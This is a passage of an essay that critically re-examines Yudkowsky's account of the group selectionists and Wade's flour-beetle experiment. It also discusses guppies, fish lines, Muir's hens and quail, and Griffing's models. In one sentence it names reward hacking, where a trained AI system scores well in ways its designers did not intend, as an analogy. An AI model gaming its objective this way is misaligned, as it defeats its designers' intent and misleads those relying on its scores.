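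Lack's approach can also explain the grouse. A cock that holds ground can breed, so he benefits from fighting for it whatever happens to the moor. It is harder to explain why the loser gives up, since he usually dies. Wynne-Edwards thought that individual selection should have made losers fight to the end, because a reckless attempt would be better than giving up their livelihood. But he also reported that territorial birds seldom have trouble dominating intruders, and that when an owner dies in winter, one of the higher-ranking outcasts takes his place. If attacks usually fail and waiting sometimes succeeds, a loser that waits may leave more offspring than one that keeps attacking.

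One of his results does not fit this explanation easily. A low-ranking male given testosterone in autumn could take ground from established males, which made him likely to survive the winter. At least some losers, then, could have won if they had been more aggressive. The individual explanation works only if aggression has disadvantages that usually outweigh this benefit. That is plausible, since fights cause injuries and displays take time from feeding, but the grouse figures do not establish it.

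### The guppies

Wynne-Edwards had thought of cannibalism. In the 1966 paper he explains that animals can limit their numbers without holding territories, and gives the example of guppies in an aquarium. Even with adequate food, they keep their population in proportion to the volume of the tank by "eating all the surplus young produced." He cites an earlier publication for this without further comment. Wade's beetle results appeared about ten years later.

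Another speaker at the conference, Alexander Kessler, came even closer to the beetle result. He had started two mouse populations at the Rockefeller University with equivalent animals in identical surroundings. Each grew to between 800 and 1,000 mice in about 13 square feet. Males attacked the young and even pregnant females, fewer newborns survived, and growth stopped although the adults were generally healthy. One population had more cannibalism than the other. In his comment in Glass's volume, Kessler said that on Wynne-Edwards's theory group selection might act on such differences, though he called this a completely theoretical construct. He did not predict that selecting for small groups would favor cannibals.

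In a paper in the 1960s book *Human Fertility and Population Problems*, Hudson Hoagland also reported that many mammals and birds kill their young when crowded and stop when density falls below a critical level.

Step 3 of Yudkowsky's argument is therefore wrong as it stands. His theory is that the brain passes over unacceptable options when it searches for answers, but the most prominent group selectionist mentioned one such option as a routine example. The guppies appear in a 1966 paper, so Wynne-Edwards may not have had them in mind in 1962, but step 3 requires more than an omission from one book.

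A weaker version of the step still holds, because Wynne-Edwards had thought of cannibalism but had not noticed that selection within the group could favour it. He treated eating young as another way for a population to stay within its limits, like territories and pecking orders, and did not ask which method would spread if an animal could use more than one. A guppy that eats its neighbours' young gets a meal and removes competitors of its own offspring, while a guppy that produces fewer young gets nothing in return. He made the same omission in his treatment of restraint. Repugnance does not explain it, since he was willing to mention cannibalism.

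Biologists in general may have had more of a blind spot about cannibalism than Wynne-Edwards did. Rosenheim and Schreiber, in *Pathways to the density-dependent expression of cannibalism*, write that cannibalism was once thought rare or aberrant, but that biologists now recognise it as widespread and as a common way for populations to regulate themselves. This gives some support to step 4, the claim that people fail to consider what they find repellent. But it concerns biologists as a whole, including those who never believed in group selection, so it cannot explain why only some of them expected restraint.

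### The case for wishful thinking

Of the group selectionists, Warder Allee has the best-documented motive. Allee, an ecologist at the University of Chicago, was a Quaker and a pacifist. The historian Gregg Mitman has connected these convictions with Allee's biology, in which cooperation is central. A scientist who hopes that humans can live without war has a reason to welcome evidence that cooperation is natural, and this hope very likely influenced what Allee chose to study.

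It is less clear that Allee's hopes made him wrong. He is best known for finding that some animals survive or reproduce better in company, which ecologists still call the Allee effect. His hopes may have helped him look for something that others had overlooked. He also thanked Sewall Wright for criticising a chapter of one of his books, which suggests that he was not avoiding mathematicians.

The evidence of wishful thinking in Wynne-Edwards is mainly his choice of words and comparisons. He calls grouse with territories an "establishment" and says migrating animals return home to resume their "citizenship". He sees brotherhood in human societies and calls ritual displays less barbarous than the use of weapons. His favourite comparison is with overfishing. A fishing fleet that takes too much will have less to catch later, and he says that similar conditions apply to any predator.

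The comparison with fishing is close to what this report calls anthropomorphic bias, since it begins with what a sensible human would do in the wolf's place. But it need not have been wishful. Wynne-Edwards had surveyed Canadian rivers for a fisheries board, and Borrello lists his knowledge of population management among the sources of the 1962 book. Someone who has spent years studying how to keep stocks from declining may see managed stocks everywhere, however he feels about starving predators. If Wynne-Edwards projected anything onto nature, it was the policy of a good fisheries manager. He knew that people often fail to follow such a policy, and the introduction to Scientific American's *Population Control in Animals* (1964) contrasts most animals with humans, whose numbers are not held constant in this way.

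The pleasant tone of much biology at the time is perhaps better evidence of wishful thinking. Biologists said that predators took only the old and sick, that pecking orders prevented wasteful fights, and that courtship displays ensured that the fittest animals mated. Decades later, Yudkowsky saw a similar pattern among amateurs, complaining that they always used group selection to arrive at a beautiful sacrifice and never did the mathematics. If the errors had nothing to do with preference, we might expect more of them to lead to unpleasant conclusions.

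But explaining traits by their benefit to the group will make nature sound benevolent even if the person explaining them is indifferent, because every such explanation ends with the group better off. Yudkowsky's amateurs also chose to argue about group selection on the internet, so they may have been drawn to it by its moral appeal, whereas Wynne-Edwards came to it through his interest in seabirds. The rival explanation also predicts that the amateurs would fail to do the mathematics.

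### Traits nobody would wish for

Wynne-Edwards's own theory was much harsher than the version in the beetle story, and it would have had little appeal for someone looking for comfort in nature. Yudkowsky contrasts cannibalism with moderate breeding that leaves food for everyone. In the grouse paper, established birds keep the population within its limits by driving the others away to starve, sicken or be killed by predators. Wynne-Edwards writes that individual advantage is "quite ruthlessly overridden" for the group's apparent benefit, and that society condemns part of each generation to die without offspring.

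He also applied group selection to traits that would neither please nor disturb anyone. He said biologists generally accepted that selection between groups could explain a species' number of chromosomes, its rate of mutation, and the fact that in fruit flies only one sex exchanges genetic material between paired chromosomes. He used it to explain the migratory forms of locusts and sterile insect castes. Some of these explanations may be right. They matter for the diagnosis because they show that he reasoned from a benefit to the group in the same way whether the trait was appealing, cruel or of interest only to specialists.

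Many of Wynne-Edwards's contemporaries had similar habits. Blomquist (2007) writes that researchers through the 1950s were often comfortable with accounts that combined several evolutionary processes, and that the dispute over levels of selection became sharp only by the mid-1960s. Ecologists also had limited mathematical training. Egerton, in *History of Ecological Sciences, Part 55*, describes how two outsiders, Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, introduced equations for animal populations in the 1920s, when few animal ecologists could follow them easily. The equations described how predator and prey numbers rise and fall, but they did not show which of two kinds of predator would replace the other, which was the question Wynne-Edwards needed to answer.

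Ignorance is only part of the explanation, because he knew that restraint conflicts with individual advantage. In his 1962 book he wrote that where the two conflict, "group selection is bound to win, because the race will suffer and decline". This argument about the eventual outcome leaves out how quickly unrestrained breeders spread inside a group and how slowly groups replace one another, so it cannot show which process takes effect first.

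By 1966 he was arguing that traits such as fertility and submissiveness depend on many genes, and that the reshuffling of genes in each generation keeps a population close to its existing average. A selfish individual's advantage would therefore largely disappear among its descendants. Reshuffling does slow selection on some combinations of genes, but it does not generally prevent selection from changing such traits. Dog breeders change behaviour and body size within a few generations, although both depend on many genes. As evidence that groups were isolated, he cited the fact that 95% of recovered grouse turned up within two kilometres of where they had been marked. But 5% of a population of 1,000 is fifty birds, enough to keep F_ST below 0.01 if they came from the whole population at random.

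These arguments have gaps, and they read like the work of someone who underestimated the difficulty. The paper's tone is less neutral when it discusses J. B. S. Haldane, a founder of population genetics, who had argued that genes for altruism were unlikely to spread. Wynne-Edwards replied that societies exist and that anyone who studies them sees individuals sacrificed every day. He thought that anyone who denied that such adaptations had evolved for the survival of the group was burying their head in the sand. But Haldane's argument was about how a trait could spread, and pointing to animals that seem to have the trait does not answer it. This reply is the clearest sign in the paper of resistance to an unwelcome theoretical argument.

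### His concession and his return

Most biologists gave up Wynne-Edwards's theory within a few years of the first models. Hamilton and Maynard Smith published theirs in 1964, and Williams's book followed in 1966. Borrello writes that the theory had largely been rejected by then. One would expect such a quick change if the main obstacle had been a missing piece of theory. The speed of the change also limits how strongly biologists as a group can have been attached to the idea that animals restrain themselves.

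Wynne-Edwards took longer. He defended the theory into the early 1970s, then told a conference in 1977 that theoretical biologists generally agreed there was no credible model in which "the slow march of group selection" could overtake the faster spread of selfish genes. "I therefore accept their opinion," he said in the paper, published in 1978. He was conceding a point about speed, which his 1962 argument had omitted. His wording suggests that he was deferring to the theorists and had not worked through the models and convinced himself.

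He soon changed his mind again and published a second book, *Evolution through Group Selection*, in 1986. Reviewers mostly ignored it or dismissed it as advocacy. His last article on the subject appeared in 1993, when he was 86. He seems to have been attached to the theory, since he gave it up under pressure and then defended it into old age. But it was also his life's work, which would explain the attachment whether or not he liked the idea of restrained animals.

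The science had also changed. David Sloan Wilson had published a new model of group selection in 1975, and Wade had shown in the laboratory that populations respond to selection between groups. Borrello reports that Wynne-Edwards began to use the work of both men. He also came to accept that individual and group selection do not always oppose each other. So the experiments that Yudkowsky treats as a refutation of the group selectionists helped to bring the best-known of them back to group selection. Wade's result supported his view that group selection could change a population, but not the idea that the outcome would be restraint.

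The wider controversy also continued after 1966. Dimond (2014), in *Three Perspectives on Multilevel Selection*, argues that it was several related debates, and finds that the theory and data have changed a great deal since the 1960s while disagreements about method have hardly changed. A biologist who returned to some form of group selection in the 1980s was therefore not simply ignoring a settled result.

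### Objections under the 2008 essay

Readers of *Anthropomorphic Optimism* raised some of these problems in its comments. One wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to be predicting the downfall of the old theories after the fact. The reply addressed the reader's other complaint, about describing brains in the language of computing, but not this one.

One objection to the wishful-thinking explanation is that modern readers who know the answer will find it obvious and look for a discreditable reason why others missed it. Yudkowsky can partly answer this, because Haldane had already given a reason to doubt that altruism would spread, and Wynne-Edwards knew it. But in 1962 biologists did not yet have the condition under which restraint spreads, so their failure to use it is little evidence of wishful thinking.

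Yudkowsky starts with a theory that failed and notes that its conclusion was attractive. To know whether attractive conclusions cause errors, we would also need to examine attractive conclusions that proved correct, such as Allee's finding that some animals do better in company. If biologists were wrong about as often when they disliked their conclusions, the appeal of restraint would not explain their mistake.

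Another commenter denied that humans fail to think of ugly solutions. When resources ran short, he wrote, people traditionally enslaved their neighbours, prevented them from having children or killed the children they had. Exposing unwanted infants was customary. He suggested that Yudkowsky imagined a tribe choosing fair limits for everybody because Yudkowsky was a good man, and so had applied anthropomorphic optimism to humans.

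Yudkowsky answered that he had claimed only that eating girls would not occur to his reader and "did not in fact occur to the group selectionists," not that no human would think of it. He added that anthropomorphism often consists of assuming that everyone resembles people in rich countries. This makes the argument more defensible as psychology, since what people find unthinkable depends on how they live. But the argument then depends more on the historical claim about the group selectionists, and the guppies are evidence against that claim.

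A third criticism concerned Yudkowsky's explanation of why people deceive themselves about their motives. He had said that sincere believers are more persuasive, so evolution made people sincerely believe what suits them. One commenter asked for evidence and said that research on deception suggests otherwise, because most people detect lies only about as well as chance. If listeners can't tell a liar from a believer, sincerity is less of an advantage. This weakens Yudkowsky's account of where the habit of rationalising comes from, but people could still rationalise for other reasons.

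### How a wish can cause a technical mistake

A mistake can be both a technical error and a result of bias. A biologist who hopes that restraint will evolve may stop checking once he finds that it benefits the group, without asking how restrained individuals fare against the others within it. His hope would then explain why he left out that comparison. Showing that his mathematics was wrong therefore does not rule out wishful thinking, though showing that he was a pacifist would not prove it either.

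Ordinary theoretical error explains more of what Wynne-Edwards wrote than wishful thinking does. He described cruel mechanisms without softening them, applied the same reasoning to chromosome numbers, and mentioned the behaviour that he supposedly could not think of. His reply to Haldane and his return to the theory in old age suggest that he was attached to it, but not that he was attached because it was pleasant. The question is more open for Allee, whose moral reasons for valuing cooperation are well documented. Neither man's record justifies Yudkowsky's confidence that the theory was an excuse for a conclusion already reached.

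Wynne-Edwards's papers, archived at Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario, could provide more direct evidence on this question than his publications. Drafts and letters from before the Basel congress might show whether he concluded that animals restrain their breeding before he had a mechanism for it, and whether he examined objections to Lack's theory more severely than objections to his own.

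A more general test would use people who have never studied evolution. Researchers could describe two imaginary species with the same costs, benefits and group structure, and ask which trait will spread in each. The trait that helps the group but loses within it would be having small families in one species, and something repellent in the other, such as parents killing their weakest young so that the neighbours' offspring have more to eat. If people wrongly predicted the small families much more often than the killings, their preferences would be affecting their forecasts. If they made the mistake about equally often for both species, the missing comparison would be enough to explain it.

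## What the beetles were selected for and what evolved

Yudkowsky treats Wade's experiment as evidence that group selection would not have produced restraint even where it was strong. The argument works only if Wade selected for what the group selectionists had in mind and his beetles did not also start to breed less.

### Three sets of colonies

Wade (1976), in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, describes selection among colonies of the red flour beetle, *Tribolium castaneum*. He counted the adults in each colony every 37 days. In one set of colonies, he bred the next generation from the colonies with the most adults, and in another set, from those with the fewest. He used a third set, in which he did not select colonies by size, to measure how individual selection within a colony affects the number of adults.

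Wade also ran a series in which colonies died out at random and beetles from surviving colonies replaced them. Much of the variation in adult numbers was then between colonies rather than within them. In the condition for restraint, this means a high F_ST, which wild predators are unlikely to have. So Yudkowsky is right that Wade created unusually good conditions for group selection.

Selection for larger colonies and selection for smaller ones both worked within three or four generations. The comparison colonies shrank from over 200 adults to about 50 in nine intervals, or about eleven months. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) gives the final averages as 178 adults in the high-number colonies and 20 in the low-number colonies.

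Yudkowsky does not mention the comparison colonies, which lost about three quarters of their adults although nobody was selecting for this. If the low-number colonies also started with about 200 adults, they lost 180, and probably would have lost about 150 of those even without selection for small colonies. Wade's selection for few adults accounts for the remaining drop, from about 50 to 20.

Some of the shared decline may not have been adaptive. Baer, Travis and Higgins (2000), in *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish*, note that inbreeding increases when each new group descends from a single old one, as Wade's did. They add that a change caused by the harmful effects of inbreeding is arguably not an adaptive response, and they mixed their own fish between rounds to limit inbreeding. Inbreeding could have reduced the number of adults in all of Wade's colonies,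 but it is a poor explanation for the differences between 178, 50 and 20, because he founded new colonies from single old ones whichever way he was selecting.

The beetle story also leaves out the high-number colonies. They ended up with almost 130 more adults than the comparison colonies, while the low-number colonies had about 30 fewer. The high-number colonies were about 3.6 times as large as the comparison colonies, which were 2.5 times as large as the low-number ones. By either measure, Wade's selection did more to keep colonies large than to make them small.

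Goldsby and colleagues report that cannibalism fell in the high-number colonies and rose in the low-number ones. They suggest that a cannibal has an advantage over the other beetles in its colony, but that a colony of cannibals tends to be small. If so, Wade's selection for many adults reduced a behaviour that benefits the individual at the group's expense. This is close to what the group selectionists believed group selection could do, although the beetles became more restrained in their cannibalism rather than in their breeding.

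### Whether the low-number colonies bred less

In his abstract, Wade names four traits as "responsible in part" for the differences in adult number: fecundity (how many eggs a beetle lays), developmental time, body weight and cannibalism. Yudkowsky mentions only cannibalism. Biologists have emphasised it too, and selection among colonies could easily act on it. In *Physiological Bases of Genetic Differences in Cannibalism Behavior*, Giray, Luyten and colleagues (2001) studied strains of the related confused flour beetle, *Tribolium confusum*, some of which inbreeding had made more cannibalistic and others less. The strains had kept their different rates of cannibalism for over two decades without selection to maintain them.

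But the beetle story's contrast between cannibalism and moderate breeding depends on what happened to fecundity. Wade does not state in his abstract whether fecundity rose or fell in the low-number colonies. Goldsby and colleagues, and Baer and colleagues, describe the role of cannibalism without mentioning fecundity. The answer should be in the detailed measurements Wade published in 1979, or in his 1980 paper with McCauley. Until someone checks them, the claim that the beetles became cannibals instead of laying fewer eggs is unconfirmed.

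The low-number colonies could have laid as many eggs as before, or even more, although fewer eggs usually mean fewer adults. *Sublethal Exposure to Diatomaceous Earth Increases Net Fecundity of Flour Beetles* reports an experiment in which confused flour beetles lived with small amounts of diatomaceous earth, a mineral powder that kills them in larger amounts. They laid fewer eggs, yet their populations grew larger, mainly because adult females ate fewer of the eggs. If egg-eating has such a large effect in Wade's species as well, a colony's size is a poor guide to how many eggs its members lay.

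If the low-number beetles did lay fewer eggs, then lower breeding evolved alongside cannibalism and Yudkowsky's contrast is false. That would not prove the group selectionists right, since a beetle made sickly by inbreeding could also lay few eggs and help its colony pass Wade's test without restraining itself. Evidence of restraint would have to show at least that the beetles could have raised more young and that their neighbours gained when they did not.

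Developmental time matters because Wade counted on a fixed day. According to *Priority determines Tribolium competitive outcome in a food-limited environment*, flour beetles typically take about 30 days to develop from egg to pupa, the stage before adulthood. If Wade's beetles grew at a similar rate, even an egg laid on the first day would have become an adult only shortly before the count on day 37. A colony whose young took a week longer would have had few adults that day and many more on day 44. Wade's abstract does not give the direction of the change in developmental time either. But slower development would have lowered the count harmlessly, so it would not make a cautionary tale.

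### Who ate whom

In Yudkowsky's version, adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae. Baer and colleagues instead attribute the evolution of population size in these beetles to "larval egg cannibalism", citing Wade's 1979 paper and his paper with McCauley. The phrase most naturally means that larvae ate eggs. Adult flour beetles eat eggs too, so the behaviour Yudkowsky describes is plausible, but the two accounts differ on which kind of cannibalism changed under selection.

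His comparison with a tribe of child-eating couples fits less well if larvae did most of the additional eating. The closer comparison would then be with children who eat their younger siblings and neighbours. That looks less like a policy that the adults of a community might adopt in a famine, and so less like an alternative that somebody should have listed beside "one child per couple".

No source has turned up for the detail that the adults ate "especially female larvae". Neither Wade's abstract nor the descriptions by Baer, Goldsby and Goodnight contain anything about the victims' sex. Carlsmith also failed to find the reported result in the paper that Yudkowsky cites.

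Wade's selection criterion gives little reason to expect a preference for eating female young. Eating a daughter or a son reduces the next count by one either way. The daughter would also have laid eggs, but her young could not have become adults before that count, so eating her would make a further difference only in later generations. The beetles ate more of the young, and adding that they preferred females makes the outcome sound as if something had worked out that the best way to shrink a population is to remove its future mothers.

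### Few adults and enough food

These corrections don't change the main result, because cannibalism did increase when Wade selected for few adults. The more serious objection is that he was not testing Wynne-Edwards's proposal.

According to Sinervo's (1997) lecture notes *Levels of Selection*, Wynne-Edwards hypothesised that groups survive by not stripping their resources, so the selection criterion is survival on a limited food supply. Wade's criterion was the number of adults in a colony on the day of the count. A colony that had eaten nearly all its flour would have passed if it had few adults, and one that had eaten little but had many adults would have failed.

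Wade had no reason to match the older hypothesis more closely. Goodnight distinguishes biologists who try to explain an existing trait, as Wynne-Edwards did, from those who impose selection and study the change that follows. Wade was one of these experimenters, who test whether selection among groups can change a trait at all. Goodnight writes that the traits they choose are not easily related to the altruistic ones in the older debate.

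A later paper, *Group Selection, Population Growth Rate, and Competitive Ability in the Flour Beetles* (Wade 1980), refers to populations of the same species selected for increased and decreased "productivity". In those terms, the low-number treatment in the 1976 experiment looks like selection for colonies that were bad at producing beetles. Cannibalism, sickness and slow growth would all be reasonable guesses about the result, and few people would expect a peaceful community with plenty to eat.

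Four hypothetical colonies show how much the two criteria can differ. They start with the same number of beetles and the same amount of flour, and every egg that isn't eaten becomes an adult.

| Colony | Eggs laid | Eggs eaten | Adults on day 37 | Adults on day 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 200 | 50 | 150 | 150 |
| Restrained | 80 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Cannibal | 200 | 170 | 30 | 30 |
| Slow to mature | 200 | 50 | 20 | 150 |

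An experimenter who wants few adults on day 37 will prefer the slow colony, then the cannibals, then the restrained breeders. If selection instead depends on survival on a fixed supply of flour, the slow colony loses its advantage because it has as many beetles to feed as the ordinary colony. The restrained breeders should outlast both.

Experiments with real beetles also suggest that a small population is not necessarily safe from collapse. *Priority determines Tribolium competitive outcome in a food-limited environment* reports that the red flour beetle had much smaller populations than the confused flour beetle when each species lived alone. Yet only the red flour beetle's populations appeared to collapse after six months, as their food ran down. The species differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show that having a smaller population caused the collapse.

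Yudkowsky combines the two criteria. In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, he says the group selectionists should have tried to predict neutrally the result of selecting for "small subpopulation sizes resistant to famine". Wade selected for small numbers but not for resistance to famine. The group selectionists were interested in small numbers mainly as a way to avoid famine.

The objection therefore defeats Yudkowsky's use of the experiment. His essay gives another reason to think the group selectionists were wrong about wild animals, which is that real predators did not restrain their breeding and their populations often crashed. He needs Wade for the claim that even strong group selection would not have produced restraint. Wade showed that one kind of strong group selection increased cannibalism, but not what would evolve if groups survived by making their food last.

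### Whether the mismatch is the lesson

A defender of the beetle story can accept all this and answer that the mismatch is the lesson. Someone writes down "few adults" and pictures calm colonies with food to spare, because the two go together in the cases that come to mind. Selection acts only on the written criterion. Wade never hoped for calm colonies, but on this reading the lesson holds as long as people who hear about his criterion tend to picture them. AI researchers call a similar gap reward hacking, in which a trained system scores well in a way its designers did not intend.

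People seem to mistake the count of adults in Wade's experiment for a measure of how a colony managed its resources. Sinervo's notes describe the experiment as selection for groups that kept up a high output at a given density and were "therefore self-limiting", and credit Wade with changing the beetles' capacity to limit themselves. Wade, however, describes selecting only for the number of adults. Yudkowsky sees a failed attempt to breed restraint and Sinervo a successful one, but both make the same mistake. Inexperience and inattention to the problem can't fully explain it, because Sinervo is a biologist and Yudkowsky was warning against this kind of confusion.

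As a criticism of the group selectionists, however, the reply is incomplete. They expected restraint to evolve because groups survive by not exhausting their food, not because groups were selected for having few adults. The lesson applies to them only if cannibalism could also satisfy their criterion.

Cannibalism probably also conserves a colony's food. In the table, 60 young survive in the restrained colony and only 30 in the cannibal colony. An egg that a beetle eats never becomes a larva that eats flour, and the beetle gets back some of the food that went into the egg. The cannibals put more food into laying eggs, so it isn't obvious which colony would last longer, but cannibalism is clearly a candidate. Wynne-Edwards would have agreed, since he described guppies that keep their numbers down by eating surplus young. The group selectionists' criterion, like Wade's, therefore did not single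 out restraint.

This repaired version of the argument is better than the original, but it rests on reasoning rather than on Wade's result. To test it, an experimenter would have to give each colony a fixed supply of flour, breed the next generation from the colonies that lasted longest, and measure both egg-laying and cannibalism. Cannibalism might increase, or it might decline if eating the young made colonies more likely to collapse when food ran short, which is one possible explanation for the red flour beetle's failure after six months.

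Yudkowsky's advice to start from the selection criterion and ask what would satisfy it is the part of his moral that holds up best. Someone who did this for Wade's low-number colonies would list fewer eggs, more deaths among the young and slower growth. Most of the list comes from asking how a beetle gets from egg to adult and what could stop it, and none of it requires special insight into alien minds.

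The experiment gives less support to the more dramatic moral, that optimization tends to turn a pleasant-sounding aim into something horrible. When Wade reversed the criterion and kept the colonies with the most adults, cannibalism declined. The species and the interval between counts were the same, so the ugly outcome in one set of colonies came from the quantity he selected for. Even in the low-number colonies, Wade thought cannibalism was only one of four traits partly responsible for the low numbers, and a change in body weight or developmental time would not disturb anyone. People who hear only about the cannibalism will overestimate how often such selection ends badly.

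The experiment also adds no support to the charge of wishful thinking. A person may wrongly assume that a population with few adults has ample food because the idea is attractive, or because smaller populations usually do have more food per head. The second reason involves no wishful thinking, and Wade's measurements do not show which reason led to the mistake.

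## Whether the cannibalism could have been predicted

By 1975, a biologist who understood natural selection and had worked with flour beetles could have put cannibalism near the top of a list of traits that selection for small colonies might produce. If so, people could have foreseen the outcome, and step 4 of Yudkowsky's argument has less to explain.

### Who gains when a colony shrinks

A beetle that eats another's egg gets a meal and removes a competitor, as a cannibal guppy does. *Cannibalism in invasive, native and biocontrol populations of the harlequin ladybird* lists these as the two clear benefits of cannibalism in general. A beetle that lays fewer eggs gets neither benefit. Both traits make the colony smaller, so breeding from the smallest colonies favours both, but competition within each colony favours cannibalism and works against laying fewer eggs.

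Cannibalism meets the condition for restraint, C/B < F_ST, more easily than restraint does. When the experimenter wants small colonies, both traits make a colony more likely to found new ones, so B is positive for both. But a cannibal gains from its behaviour, which makes C negative. Since F_ST is never below zero, cannibalism, unlike restraint, meets the condition however similar the colonies are. If eating eggs did the cannibal no good, C would be zero, and the slightest difference between colonies would still be enough.

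Cannibalism also has a larger effect on the number of adults. The ecologist Monte Lloyd published a paper on the "self regulation of adult numbers by cannibalism" in Wade's species in 1968, and population biologists have used a simple model that draws on it. In the model, each adult produces potential recruits at a rate X and dies at a rate D. Each adult also has a small chance, c, of stopping any given recruit from growing up, mainly by eating it. With A adults in the colony, a recruit escapes them all with probability e^(−cA). The population stops growing when recruits replace the adults that die, which gives

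X × e^(−cA) = D, or A = ln(X/D) / c

Suppose X is 20 times D and c is 0.02. The colony then settles at about 150 adults. If every beetle lays half as many eggs, it settles at 115, because more of the remaining young survive when there are fewer adults. If every beetle instead eats at twice the rate, it settles at 75. To reach 75 without eating more, the beetles would have to lay 78% fewer eggs. These figures illustrate why a small change in cannibalism can shrink a colony as much as a drastic change in breeding. They don't describe Wade's experiment, because he counted young colonies on a fixed day instead of waiting for them to settle.

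The cannibal's advantage is limited because it can catch a disease from its victim or get hurt, and in a colony with few founders it will often eat its own relatives. Pointer, Gage and Spurgin (2021), in *Tribolium beetles as a model system in evolution and ecology*, report that some groups of closely related beetles eat each other less. They also say that the lasting differences in cannibalism between laboratory strains, such as those Giray and colleagues studied, may give neither the more nor the less cannibalistic beetles an advantage. A biologist in 1975 therefore could not have been certain that cannibalism would increase, but had good reason to think it more likely than restraint, since restraint by definition puts the individual at a disadvantage and cannibalism may well benefit it.

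### What beetle researchers knew before 1976

Cannibalism in flour beetles was an established research topic before Wade's experiments. Thomas Park, an ecologist at the University of Chicago, and three colleagues published a paper on "cannibalistic predation" in the beetles in 1965. They found that beetles ate more of their own kind as crowding increased, until the cannibals were full. Ho and Dawson (1966), in *Egg Cannibalism by Tribolium Larvae*, compared two species and found that larvae of the red flour beetle, which Wade later used, ate far more eggs than larvae of the confused flour beetle. The difference was largest among larvae four to fourteen days old.

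Mertz and Robertson (1970), in *Some Developmental Consequences of Handling, Egg‐eating, and Population Density*, came closest to predicting the result. They reared red flour beetle larvae and found that those that ate eggs grew faster. They noted that cannibalism helps to regulate the beetles' numbers and suggested that natural selection may favour it. Both parts of the argument, that cannibalism made colonies smaller and that it could benefit the cannibal, were therefore in print six years before Wade's experiment appeared.

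Wade almost certainly knew this work. Park co-supervised his 1975 doctorate at Chicago, and Lloyd and Mertz both sat on his committee. However, there is no known statement by Wade of what he expected, so we cannot say that he predicted the outcome. Warder Allee, one of the three group selectionists Yudkowsky names, also knew the beetles. According to Pointer and colleagues, he worked out the Allee effect while analysing flour beetle data, but that does not show that he ever considered cannibalism as a product of selection.

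Someone who already knows the outcome can easily exaggerate how clearly the literature pointed to cannibalism, because researchers had studied other effects of crowding as well. Pointer and colleagues describe how the beetles' chemical secretions build up in the flour and cause females to lay fewer eggs. Crowded larvae also develop more slowly and become lighter adults. Wade named these three effects and cannibalism as partly responsible for the differences between his colonies. A specialist could have listed all four in advance, but would have found it harder to say how much each would contribute.

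The fall in egg-laying is especially a problem for the beetle story because the beetles already had a way of breeding less in crowded conditions. Pointer and colleagues cite evidence that this response shares a genetic basis with the tendency to leave a crowded place, which suggests that the response varies between beetles and that selection could change it. So the specialist could not have dismissed laying fewer eggs as something beetles don't do. The reason to rank it below cannibalism was that it puts the individual beetle at a disadvantage.

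Pointer and colleagues also report that female flour beetles eat more of their own kind than males do, which may bear on Yudkowsky's phrase "especially female larvae". Someone retelling the research could have produced a claim like his by confusing the sex of the cannibals with the sex of the victims, although nothing shows that this happened.

### Fish that did not respond

Baer and colleagues also selected for small groups in a small livebearing fish and got neither cannibals nor restrained breeders. This suggests that such selection does not reliably produce cannibals, which makes the beetle result less useful as a guide to other species.

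The researchers collected about 1,000 adult fish from each of two rivers, one in Florida and one in South Carolina, and set up eight separate lines of four tanks each. Every six weeks they counted the fish. In four of the lines they kept the two fullest tanks, and in the other four they kept the two emptiest. They then mixed the fish from each line's two remaining tanks and restocked all four tanks with about 44 fish each. After six rounds, the lines selected for large numbers averaged 160 fish and those selected for small numbers averaged 143. The lines varied so much that this difference could easily have been chance. Two of the four low-number lines ended up with more fish than two of the four high-number lines.

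A larger experiment might have found a weak response. Baer and colleagues estimated the fraction of a population's difference from the average that its descendants inherit, and their experiment could rule out values of 0.4 or more. In flour beetle populations of similar size, selection for small numbers had given values of about 0.7 to 1, so an effect that strong would probably have been visible in the fish.

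Baer and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the difference. Mixing fish from two tanks kept the populations more alike than Wade's and limited inbreeding. They think the most likely reason is that their fish lacked the kind of inherited behaviour towards one another, such as egg-eating, that made beetle colonies differ in size. Selection can increase a behaviour only if some animals are already more prone to it than others and pass that tendency on.

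The timing of the counts may also have hidden a response. A tank that had a burst of births just before a count would look full, but at the next count it would contain many females that had not yet given birth. The experimenters would then have been selecting partly for when the fish bred. Fish in all the lines may also have adjusted their breeding to crowding, since females of this species that grow up in crowded conditions have fewer and larger young. If every fish makes the same adjustment, selecting among tanks will not change it.

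Someone who had concluded from the beetle story that selection for small groups ends in cannibalism would have been wrong about these fish, and so would a group selectionist who expected restraint. Predicting the result required knowing what inherited differences the fish had, which Baer and colleagues did not know when they began. They write that they were disappointed by what they call the first general failure to detect a response to this kind of selection.

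### Hens, quail and viruses

Breeding hens for higher egg production had opposite results depending on whether the breeder selected individual hens or whole cages. William Muir, an animal breeder at Purdue University, wanted hens that laid more eggs when several shared a cage. David Sloan Wilson describes the experiment on the website ProSocial World. In one treatment, Muir bred from the best layer in each cage, and egg production fell because many of these hens had done well by attacking their cage-mates. In the other, he bred from all the hens in the best cages, and production rose by 160% in six generations.

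Muir agrees on the main point in his own summary, in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013). Birds from the individually selected line pecked each other's feathers out and more of them died from pecking and cannibalism, while birds from the group-selected line had nearly perfect plumage and few or none died.

When Muir selected the best cages, the hens became more peaceful, although an aggressive hen would still have done better than her neighbours. This is the sort of pleasant ending that Yudkowsky warns people not to expect. An observer who assumed that optimization usually ends in something ugly would have been right about selecting the best layers but wrong about selecting the best cages. To predict both results, the observer had to ask whether a hen could score well by harming the others. She could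 do so when Muir compared her with her cage-mates, but not when he counted the eggs of the whole cage.

Theory can put a number on this. Muir and colleagues draw on work by the geneticist Bruce Griffing, who separated the effect of an animal's genes on itself from their effect on the animals around it. Suppose a breeder wants heavier birds, houses unrelated birds together and chooses the heaviest. In Griffing's theory, the gain is proportional to

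direct variance + (number of cage-mates × covariance)

The direct variance measures how much birds differ in the genes that affect their own weight. The covariance is negative if genes that make a bird heavier tend to make its cage-mates lighter. For quail in cages of sixteen, Muir and colleagues estimated a direct variance of 24.6 and a covariance of −1.2. Adding the covariance once for each of the fifteen cage-mates gives 24.6 − 18, or 6.6, so competition between the birds would cancel almost three quarters of the gain. Had the covariance been −2, the sum would have been −5.4, and breeding from the heaviest birds would have produced lighter ones. Selection for egg-laying could reduce the number of eggs in the same way.

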